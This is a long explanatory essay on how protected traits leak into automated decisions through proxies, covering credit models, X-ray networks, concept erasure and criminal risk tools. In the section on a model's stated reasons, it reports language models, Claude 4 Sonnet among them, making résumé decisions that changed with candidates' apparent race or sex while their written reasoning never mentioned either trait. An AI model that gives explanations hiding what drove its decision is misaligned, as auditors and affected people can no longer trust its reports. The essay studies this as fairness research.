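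More flexible models can use combinations of inputs that a linear model cannot, such as a fact that matters only for people of a certain age. Fairness researchers have worried that these models predict better partly because they infer people's race. A 2022 study of American mortgages by Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional models for predicting default with machine-learning models. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning models, mainly because these models captured more complicated relationships between the permitted inputs and default, and to a lesser extent because they inferred race.

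The legal scholar Talia Gillis was more critical of deletion in *The Input Fallacy*, published the same year. Gillis simulated credit pricing with mortgage data and argued that removing protected characteristics from the inputs cannot guarantee that a model ignores them. Including those characteristics could even reduce differences between groups.

The two results are compatible because inputs may be enough to reveal someone's race even if that information does little to improve a model's predictions. How much it improves them depends on how well race predicts default once the model has income, debts and payment history. In Tschantz's terms, high proxy capacity does not imply much proxy use.

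### Training with the trait and predicting without it

Weight moves to the postcode only because region of birth is missing during training. This suggests including the trait in training and neutralising it afterwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed such a method and illustrated it with data from an American programme that predicts how long people will remain unemployed. They concluded that the method could eliminate proxy effects and predict better than a model without the contentious inputs.

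Yang and Dobbie use the same approach. They train a model on every input, including race, so that the weight on each other input reflects only how well it predicts the outcome among people of the same race. Then, to score a person, they replace that person's race with the average for the whole population. Two people who differ only in race therefore get the same score.

In the tax office example, including region of birth in training would reduce the postcode's weight to zero. If the office then averaged the two groups' probabilities, everyone with a mismatch would score about 37%, and the office would investigate all 471 of them, wherever they lived. Some inputs correlated with birthplace would still be useful under this method. Living in the district from the previous section, which has twice the fraud rate within each group, would still raise a person's score, but only for the part of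 the difference unrelated to birthplace. Deleting the district from the inputs would lose that part as well.

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on 264,379 criminal cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013. All the defendants were Black or white men whom judges had released before trial, and 76% were Black. The model predicted whether they would miss a court date from eleven inputs, including age, current charges and past convictions, all of which correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

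| Model | Share of released defendants who were Black | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race used in training, then averaged | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained only on white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% |

If police arrest Black people too readily, a criminal record may mean less for a Black defendant than for a white one. To address this, Yang and Dobbie's last method estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. This helps only if the records of white defendants are more reliable.

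Deleting race made most of the difference in Yang and Dobbie's results, although they emphasise the effects of proxies. This raised the Black share of released defendants by 5.9 percentage points, and neutralising the proxies added only 0.9 points. That additional gain fell to 0.4 points when the simulation released 70% of defendants. Race had a modest weight (3.5 percentage points), and most of the other weights barely changed when the researchers deleted it. Birthplace is much easier to infer from the invented postcode than race appears to have been from these eleven inputs.

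A small percentage can still affect many people. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, if the city released half of all defendants, averaging race instead of deleting it would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with only 76 more missed court dates. Fewer white defendants would have been released, since the total number released stays the same. These estimates are based on defendants whom judges released, so they may not hold for those whom judges detained.

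The method's main difficulty is legal. An office must collect a trait to include it in training, and a strict any-factor rule might seem to forbid this even when the purpose is to stop the trait from influencing anyone's score. Yang and Dobbie argue that American constitutional law should allow it, because nobody's own race affects the prediction. As of 2020, they knew of no criminal justice system that used either of their methods.

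### Testing inputs one at a time

Lenders in the United States have long had to decide which inputs might count as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a study by Emily Black and colleagues found lenders often combine human judgement with improvised statistics and keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Sharma proposes a more consistent test. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

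Common statistics such as correlation measure how closely an input is related to a group on average, so they can miss an input that reveals the group only at certain values. In one of Sharma's experiments with 10,000 synthetic records, the correlation between the input and the group was only 0.02, but the group made up 91% of the most revealing tenth of the records, compared with 20% of the population.

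The proposed test divides an input into regions. A region can be a single value, such as a country of birth, or a range, such as a tenth of the population by income. The test flags the input if the group's share of any region reaches a threshold.

The threshold has to depend on the size of the group, since a region that is 40% group B would be remarkable if the group made up 3% of the population but not if it made up half. Sharma therefore fixes a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly belonging to the region points to the group, and converts it into a share:

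T = Lp ÷ (1 − p + Lp)

T is the threshold, L is the chosen likelihood ratio and p is the group's share of the population. With a ratio of 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

The outcome then depends on the ratio, which is 19 in the synthetic experiments and 3 in an experiment with census data. The tax office's inputs show how much the ratio matters.

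| Fact | Share of people with it who are from group B | Likelihood ratio | Flagged at 3? | Flagged at 19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the postcode | 90% | 9 | Yes | No |
| Lives in the district with more fraud | 71% | 2.4 | No | No |
| Any one of the nine facts | 70% | 2.3 | No | No |
| Has an income mismatch | 56% | 1.3 | No | No |

With a limit of 19, the office could keep the postcode that makes its list 92% group B. Sharma lets each organisation choose its limit and suggests looking at the ratios of inputs that lenders already accept despite differences between groups, such as credit scores. This would make decisions more consistent, but a lender would still choose how strict its own test is, and existing practice would partly determine what counts as strict.

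The test measures only what an input reveals, not whether a model uses the input or why it predicts the outcome. The test can therefore be used to screen an input before anyone builds a model. But unlike the comparison that Prince and Schwarcz suggest, the test can't distinguish an input that is useful only because it reveals a trait from one that is useful for another reason.

### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

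Sharma also proposes an alternative to deleting an input that fails the test. A program learns to correct each person's value for that input, using the person's other inputs to calculate the correction. Training keeps the corrections as small as possible while ensuring that no region of the input reveals the group too clearly. The program needs data on group membership only during training.

In experiments with synthetic data, every input that had failed the test passed it after adjustment. When the original input was a strong predictor, adjusting it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

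The improvement was similar in Californian census data from 2018. The model used education, among other inputs, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. People whose race the census recorded as "some other race alone" made up about 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The 29% share was just above the 28% threshold for a ratio of 3, so education failed the test. With one setting of the method, the highest share in any region fell to 16%, and education kept 77% of its contribution to accuracy. Random noise strong enough to bring the share below 20% eliminated that contribution.

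The adjustment may achieve less than these figures suggest. The final model receives the adjusted input and all the other inputs used to calculate the correction. A sufficiently flexible model could learn the correction and undo it, restoring the original input. Together, the inputs can therefore reveal as much about the group as before, even though the adjusted input reveals less on its own.

Sharma acknowledges that the framework tests inputs one at a time, so several inputs can each pass and still reveal group membership when combined. Such combinations may even be essential for predicting who will repay a loan if creditworthiness differs between groups. Each of the tax office's nine facts would pass at a ratio of 3, but together they would produce nearly the same list as the postcode, which fails. To catch this, Sharma relies on separate checks of how a model's decisions affect different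 groups.

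## Can traits be separated from other information inside neural networks and language models?

A trait can be removed by deleting its column only when the data comes in columns. If the tax office gave a neural network the letters that taxpayers write, a taxpayer's region might show in spelling, vocabulary and place names. Nobody could cross out every trace of it. The network would turn the text of each letter into thousands of intermediate sums, called its internal features, and calculate the probability of fraud from them.

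As with proxies, someone may be able to read a person's region from the internal features even if the network doesn't use it. If the network does use it, the office may or may not be able to remove it and still detect fraud. A toy network with two internal features shows the difference. Let m be 1 for a taxpayer with an income mismatch and 0 for anyone else, and let r be 1 for group B and 0 for group A.

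first feature = m + r

second feature = m − r

Half the sum of the two features is m, the mismatch, and half their difference is r, the region of birth, so anyone who sees both features can tell where the taxpayer was born. If the network's last step adds the features with equal weights, r cancels out and region has no effect on the score. Region does affect the score if the weights are unequal. Deleting one feature would not separate region from the mismatch, because the other feature still mixes them. This is a simple case of entanglement, in which information about a trait and information relevant to the task share the same features.

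### Reading race from X-rays

Researchers test whether a model's internal features contain information about a trait by training a probe, a simple second model, to predict the trait from those features. The scores below use Ceccon and colleagues' scale for tabular data, on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

The best-known example is race in medical images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) first trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 for Black patients and did almost as well on X-rays from other hospitals. Researchers usually cite the published version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), by its first author, Judy Gichoya.

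The team then looked for the source of the information. Body mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did so with at most 0.61. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, left the score at 0.96 in one dataset. Dividing the images into nine squares and blacking out each in turn made almost no difference. A network that saw only the top left square still scored 0.87. Networks could still predict race after the team filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

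Later work has identified some of the cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study that recovered race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026), a method for describing in words how sets of X-rays differ, attributes most of the networks' success to factors other than biology. But these findings don't identify any single part of the image that a hospital could delete to remove the information about race.

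### Does diagnosis depend on race?

Banerjee and colleagues also examined a network trained only to detect disease. They kept its internal features fixed and trained a new last layer to predict race. The retrained network scored 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such networks were likely to pick up racial cues and use them in diagnosis.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that this test cannot establish whether a network uses a trait. The study repeated the test on four networks, two of which had never been trained on X-rays.

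| Source of the internal features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs cannot have learned to look for race in X-rays, yet race can be predicted from its features as accurately as from those of the disease networks. X-ray images contain information about race, and almost any calculation on an image preserves some of it. Accurate prediction of race from a disease network's features is therefore little evidence about whether the network uses race, though a failure to predict it would have been good evidence that the network does not. Glocker and colleagues also examined how the disease network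 arranged patients and found no strong evidence that it used race, though they could not exclude weak effects.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured use more directly. They used six networks to compute features for about 230,000 X-rays. From each feature they subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, such as race. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and recorded how much worse it detected ten kinds of finding. Unlike deleting a column, this subtraction also removes any traces of the attribute that a linear formula can find in the other features.

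Probes could detect sex with a score of 0.94, but removing it lowered the classifiers' scores by less than 0.001 on average. Race was detectable at 0.83, and removing it lowered the scores by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect, at 0.77, but removing it lowered the scores by 0.018. The most important factor was how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's records, which explained about half of the variation in these losses.

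A small drop in a model's average score can still matter to individuals near a threshold. The tax office's model scores about 0.82 with both the mismatch and region of birth, and 0.785 with the mismatch alone. The difference is only 0.035, but region determines whether the office investigates anyone in group A. The drop for race in the X-ray study was more than twenty times smaller, so race probably determines far fewer cases there, but the average does not rule out that it determines some.

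Some researchers instead treat unequal errors between groups as evidence that a network uses a trait. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that disease-classification networks for several kinds of image encode age, sex and race in their features, and argues that this leads to unfair differences between groups. Kim and colleagues' results count against a simple version of that argument. Of their six networks, one that relied most on race had the smallest difference in performance between racial groups.

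*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation of many unequal errors. The researchers tested 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in how well any model ranked patients. But each model applied one threshold to everyone, and in one hospital 107 models had significantly different false alarm rates by race. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Models built on a network with random weights showed the same pattern. Unequal errors can therefore arise even if a network has learned nothing about race, for example because one group's scores are higher overall.

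### Changing the input to a language model

It is easier to test what information a language model uses than to test an image model, because an auditor can change the name on a résumé but cannot easily change the signs of race in an X-ray. However, a name is only one of many clues to a person's traits in a text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer personal attributes from text, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) concerns dialect, which remains after every name is removed because it is part of the wording.

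Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen real résumés for job interviews. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They also told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With these instructions, interview rates hardly differed by race or sex in a simple version of the task.

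The instructions stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The differences stayed about the same when the researchers removed phrases about diversity from one company's description, so diversity language alone did not explain them. An office that audits its model under simple test conditions might therefore miss a trait's effect on real decisions.

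Removing the names was not enough either. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés about membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

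Stronger evidence came from editing the models' internal features. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on invented texts about Black and white people and averaged the features for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of features. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its features along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer and every word. They did the same for sex.

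After the edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked for the college résumés, although the researchers had derived it from texts that did not mention those colleges. The models had probably inferred race from the college and used it. The edit's effect on the decisions is evidence of that use, whereas a probe could have shown only that the information was present.

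After the edit, two models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point, while two others' fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points. The latter two had stopped giving usable answers under a cruder edit, which set the features to zero along the direction instead of moving them to the midpoint. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show different biases.

### How to erase a trait from internal features

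Concept erasure is the attempt to remove a trait from a network's features. In an early method, iterative nullspace projection (2020), a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the trait. The probe's weights define a direction in feature space, and the researcher sets everyone's position along that direction to the same value. Other directions may still reveal the trait, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited features and repeats the process until a probe does no better than guessing. Each round may also remove information that the task needs. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an alternative that works like a game, in which one side fits a linear predictor to recover the trait and the other edits the features to prevent it.

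*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. It relies on the fact that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess about which of two groups someone belongs to only if the groups' average features differ. LEACE makes the averages equal, and it changes the features less than any other linear edit that does so. The formula is:

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

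x is the list of a person's features, x′ is the edited list and μ is the average list across everyone. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P keeps only the part along the direction in which the groups differ, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the original features.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a concept's direction from a generative model's features, a common way to delete the concept, is a special case of LEACE when the features are already standardised. LEACE's guarantee and limits therefore apply to that edit too.

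### What the guarantee leaves out

The toy network shows how much a linear guarantee can miss. In the tax office's data, 5.28% of group B and 4.14% of group A have a mismatch. LEACE removes r by making half the difference between the two features the same for everyone. It must also equalise the two groups' average mismatch, so half the sum, which was exactly 0 or 1 before, takes the following values.

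| | With a mismatch | Without a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Group B | 0.9943 | −0.0057 |

Both groups now average 0.0471, and the erasure guarantee holds, since no linear formula can use these values to predict region better than a constant guess. But anyone who notices the pattern can still identify every taxpayer's region, because group A's values lie just above a whole number and group B's lie just below one.

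Much of the information also survives in real features, although they are less tidy. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied LEACE to the features of chest X-rays, then trained linear probes and small neural networks to recover three traits. These are the scores for features from RAD-DINO, a network specialised in X-rays.

| Trait | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
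|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Race | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

Sex remained almost perfectly readable. Even the linear probe did better than chance, perhaps because LEACE was fitted to single images but tested on averages for each patient. LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, so an auditor who tests a linear probe on those data will always get a reassuring result.

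Incomplete erasure can still change what a model does. Before erasure, Askari and Golnari's classifiers mislabeled sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were under 40. Erasure narrowed the gap in this error rate between these patients and the largest age group from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network's features, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO's. The classifiers' overall score fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gap between Black and white patients hardly changed with RAD-DINO's features, and the change with the other network's features was too uncertain to interpret.

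Karvonen and Marks edited models that had already been trained, so the models could not learn a new way to detect race. If an office trains a flexible model after the edit, that model could learn to use any non-linear traces of race that remain.

### When the trait and the task are related

In the toy network, LEACE also gave taxpayers with the same mismatch different values depending on where they were born. Group B has more mismatches because more of its members commit fraud, and the edit can equalise the averages only by lowering everyone's value in group B relative to group A. Honest people in group B therefore end up with lower values, on average, than honest people in group A.

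He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. Suppose a linear score predicts fraud and, among people with the same true outcome, has the same average in both regions. Since group B contains more fraud, its overall average must be higher. But LEACE removes any difference between the overall averages. So the score must either stop predicting fraud or differ between regions among people with the same true outcome. An office that used LEACE to comply with a strict any-factor rule would therefore be adjusting scores by region, but in the opposite direction.

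The association is much stronger in their medical example. The task is to detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. A tube is not a trait, but the mathematics is the same. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own variant, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung.

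| What a model tries to detect | Original features | LEACE | Separate erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE badly damaged the linear model's ability to detect the disease but hid the tube no better than the variant did. In the toy network, separate erasure would leave the mismatch unchanged and remove everything about region except what the mismatch implies. This is closer to what someone would want if they objected to the use of birthplace but not of undeclared income. To fit this erasure, the office would need reliable records of both region and fraud. Some combinations can also be too rare to learn from. Only about 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

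When the trait and the task are only weakly related, linear erasure does little harm to task performance, but it also offers little protection against other methods of recovering the trait. A study by He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities. After linear erasure with LEACE, linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

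Knowing each person's trait at the time of the edit does not solve the problem. He and colleagues tested a method that subtracts from every feature the part that the trait predicts. Among patients with the same diagnosis, neural networks then detected the tube more easily than from the original features, with scores 0.07 to 0.14 higher. Subtracting a fixed amount from one group's features creates a new pattern that a network can detect, much like the values just below a whole number in the toy network.

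### Separating features without labels

All these methods need examples labelled with the trait. Without labels, a network would have to learn what researchers call disentangled features, with one for region, another for conduct and so on. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such features from unlabelled data alone is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. An office that has no ethnicity labels because it may not collect them would therefore need such assumptions to separate ethnicity from other features.

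Different sets of features can explain the same data equally well. Suppose two independent causes, a and b, both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A program given only the resulting data cannot determine whether the true causes are a and b or the two mixtures. If it learns the mixtures, each of its features will contain some of both causes. Francesco Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), sketches the general proof, in which changing a single feature in one description changes every feature in the other.

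Labels or well-founded assumptions can rule out the wrong descriptions, so the theorem does not make it impossible to separate a trait from conduct. But Locatello and colleagues also found that, in practice, researchers did not seem able to identify well-disentangled models without labels. A rule that forbids an office to record a trait can therefore make it harder to keep the trait out of its decisions, or even to check whether the trait affects them.

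### A model's stated reasons

When a language model explains a decision in words, it can omit a trait that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait. A keyword search and a review by another language model found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning of three other models that made biased decisions.

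The written reasoning may affect the decision. In one setting, asking the models for reasoning before the answer eliminated the racial difference in interview rates. But the difference returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and the stated reasons gave no sign of it.

Suppose the tax office has a language model read each file and explain its recommendation. For a taxpayer in group B, the model correctly writes that declared income is €15,000 below the employer's figure, and it recommends an investigation. It might still have recommended no action on an otherwise identical file from group A. A lawyer arguing that the assessment does not rest solely on a profile would look for a substantial, verifiable fact like this one, but the explanation is poor evidence that birthplace made no difference to the recommendation.

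An auditor can test whether the birthplace was decisive by changing only the birthplace. To prove that it was the sole basis, the auditor would have to keep it fixed and change everything else to see whether the recommendation ever changed. Nobody can try every version of a long file, and a vendor can rebut the charge by showing that one other fact clearly matters. In the résumé experiment, apparent race or sex was decisive in 63 cases, but changing it didn't alter the decision on other résumés, so their contents must have mattered too. A decisive-factor rule would catch those 63 decisions, but a sole-basis rule would probably catch none of them.

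## Are records of what people did free of information about who they are?

An accurate record of someone's conduct can still depend on which group they belong to. Suppose the invented tax office used birthplace as an input last year, with its 35% threshold. It investigated 264 people with an income mismatch, all from group B, and found the 120 who had committed fraud. This year it deletes birthplace and adds a new input, an earlier finding of fraud. Such a finding is a checkable fact about conduct, but everyone who has one was born in region B, even though a third of the people who committed fraud are in group A.

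If the office had investigated everyone with a mismatch, it would have found 60 frauds in group A as well. Group B would still have had twice as many findings, because fraud is twice as common there. Criminologists separate these two causes: differences in how often groups commit crimes (differential participation) and in how often officials pursue them (differential selection).

### How much of a racial gap comes from criminal history

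Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, examined 34,794 Black and white US federal offenders. Probation officers had scored them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which covers criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitudes. Officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them, but it plays no part in federal sentencing.

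Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than white offenders on average. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black offender would outscore a randomly chosen white offender about 60% of the time. Criminal history, the part of the score that most clearly records conduct, accounted for 66% of the gap.

That is awkward for critics who want to keep criminal history and remove other factors. According to Skeem and Lowenkamp, the legal scholar Sonja Starr accepts criminal history in sentencing but rejects factors such as employment and marital history, partly because people perceive them as proxies for race and poverty.

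Bernard Harcourt, another legal scholar, objects to the use of criminal history itself. He argues that it has become a proxy for race, so a risk score based largely on it is also a proxy for race. *History, Race, and Prediction*, an essay that discusses Harcourt's work, says that American prediction tools used fewer factors over time, although one popular tool went back to using many.

Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, responds to reformers who wanted to use risk scores to decide which prisoners to release early. Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) summarises the concern that white prisoners would benefit disproportionately, so racial disparities would grow even as the prison population fell. In the 2015 version of the paper, Harcourt concedes that the scores help politicians justify releasing people, but considers the harm to racial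 justice too great and would rather send fewer people to prison.

Skeem and Lowenkamp deny that criminal history is a proxy for race. By their definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted reoffending as well as anything else could, including the two together. They conclude that criminal history is a mediator, meaning that it is correlated with race and explains much of the connection between race and future arrests.

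This answers a different question from Harcourt's, which is whether early release favours white prisoners. That depends on how criminal records are distributed between racial groups, and a mediator can pass on the effects of unequal policing as easily as those of unequal offending. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that records reflect both, in proportions that researchers dispute and that vary with the type of crime.

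The gap between Black and white groups also depends on how an agency scores criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 21 studies in which the two groups differed by 0.06 standard deviations on one criminal history scale that predicts reoffending well. On the criminal history scores in four sets of sentencing guidelines, the difference was between 0.19 and 0.29. An agency can therefore reduce the gap without ignoring past crimes, as long as the scoring method it chooses predicts equally well.

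In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that excluding factors that correlate with race is superficial at best and possibly counterproductive, because any prediction based on an unequal past will carry that inequality forward.

### Testing a score against arrests

The usual reply to Harcourt is that earlier crimes predict later ones. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black and white offenders with the same PCRA score had essentially the same probability of a new arrest. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports that early studies of the PCRA and COMPAS found predictive bias by sex but not by race. According to Palo Alto University, the PCRA also overestimates reoffending by older people and underestimates it by younger people. One likely reason is that older people have had more years to acquire a record.

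Even a score that means the same thing in every group can burden innocent people unequally. Chouldechova derives this from a formula:

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

Here f is the share of innocent people who are flagged, p is the share of the group that offends, v is the share of flagged people who offend and c is the share of offenders who are flagged. Suppose that in both groups, 38% of the people the tax office flags have committed fraud, and the office flags 60% of those who commit it. Since fraud is twice as common in group B, the office must flag about 4% of honest people in group B and only 2% in group A.

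The formula assumes that the office knows who offended, but studies of reoffending usually have data only on who was arrested. If the tax office checked its scores against last year's findings, it would see fraud in 45% of group B's mismatches and in none of group A's, because it never investigated group A. A model that gave everyone in group A a score of zero would therefore appear perfectly accurate for that group.

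Policing is rarely so one-sided, but the same error can occur on a smaller scale. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more arrests both before and after they are scored. The extra arrests raise both the prediction and the measured outcome, which makes the score look accurate. The problem is probably smaller for crimes that victims report than for drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people.

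The tax office could solve the problem by auditing a random sample of returns. If it thoroughly checked 1,000 from each group, it would expect to find about 20 frauds in group A and 40 in group B. Police have no equivalent, since they can't investigate a random sample of people for burglary.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses only a person's age and criminal justice history. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed it for American courts, and judges consult it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It produces separate scores for missing a court date and for a new arrest, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest. Its published scoring rule for a new arrest has a maximum of 13 points.

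| Fact about the defendant | Points | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | A trait |
| Another charge already pending | 3 | An accusation |
| Earlier conviction for a misdemeanour | 1 | A past offence |
| Earlier conviction for a felony | 1 | A past offence |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 or 2 | Past offences |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 or 2 | Past conduct towards the court |
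| Earlier sentence of imprisonment | 2 | A judge's decision |

Much of a criminal history records what officials did. The item that adds the most points to the score is only an accusation. An earlier prison sentence adds two points on top of the conviction that led to it, so two people who committed the same crime can get different scores because one had a harsher judge.

Missed court dates have the closest evidential proximity to whether someone will miss another court date. They are less closely connected to a new arrest, and none of the inputs is about a particular future crime.

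Evaluations have found smaller effects than either side might expect. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge the PSA scores in some cases and withheld them in others. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women but had little effect on racial differences.

The research organisation MDRC studied reforms in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, that included the PSA. Courts there used money bail less and released more people, with no detectable rise in missed court dates or new charges, but racial disparities remained. Because the county changed several practices at once, the study can't isolate the score's effect. Neither evaluation supports Harcourt's warning that risk scores would make disparities much worse, though both concern release before trial and Harcourt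 was writing about release from prison.

### Driving patterns as grounds for suspicion

A fact about conduct can also be accurate, recent and unaffected by earlier policing, yet have little to do with any crime. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers through a network of number-plate cameras. A program flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they were going and their route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car.

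A route is a conduct-linked fact only if investigators can connect it with a particular act of smuggling, even though driving is conduct and the cameras record it more reliably than most witnesses could. Suppose that one in 10,000 cars on a road carries smuggled goods or people, and that a certain pattern of travel is 20 times as common among those cars as among the rest. The pattern has the same likelihood ratio as the tax office's mismatch, but about 499 of every 500 drivers who match it are innocent.

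Travel patterns also reveal where people live and work. People with family or customers near the Mexican border have ordinary reasons to make short trips there, and many of them are Latino. Some financial habits are similarly revealing. In one case the Associated Press described, police stopped a small delivery company's driver, found cash and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. The owner explained that customers commonly paid in cash, and prosecutors brought no charges.

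Courts have had little chance to consider whether such patterns justify a stop. According to the Associated Press, police often gave another reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror, and the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of court documents. Since 1996, the US Supreme Court has allowed police to stop a driver for a genuine traffic violation whatever their motive. The Border Patrol does not appear to have published the share of its flags that lead to evidence of a crime, either overall or by ethnic group.

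### OxRec in the Dutch probation service

OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford, combines a criminal record with traits and personal circumstances. The Dutch probation service began using it in 2018 to estimate whether suspects and offenders would commit another crime within one or two years. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) lists the tool's thirteen inputs in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a critical report published in February 2026.

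| Kind of information | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Traits | Sex, age |
| Offences and punishment | Whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent convictions, length of detention |
| Other conduct | Alcohol misuse, drug misuse |
| Circumstances | Marital status, education, job, income, neighbourhood score, mental health problems |

A trait can affect predicted risk more than conduct does. If a male prisoner has a 22% predicted risk of violent reoffending within two years, the published Dutch formula would give a woman with otherwise identical answers about 8%, which is low rather than medium risk. Drug misuse would raise the man's figure only to about 29%.

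*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested the tool on 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation in the Netherlands. The tool ranked a person who reoffended violently above one who did not about 68% of the time, compared with 76% in an earlier Swedish test. Its errors depended heavily on the threshold.

| Group | Threshold for violent reoffending | Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | Missed, among those who did |
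|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 10% (medium risk) | 68% | 9% |
| Prisoners | 30% (high risk) | 6% | 88% |
| People on probation | 10% (medium risk) | 41% | 29% |

Fazel and colleagues could not calculate error rates for immigrants because the Dutch data did not identify them. The inspectorate found that the probation service had never measured discrimination either, even after law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity.

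Researchers trained the original model on Swedish prisoners and included migration background as an input. For Dutch use, the developers gave everyone 30.75% of that input's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. This is essentially the method Yang and Dobbie later proposed for race. The weight is slightly negative, so if the tool had kept the input, people with a migration background would have scored a little lower than others with the same answers.

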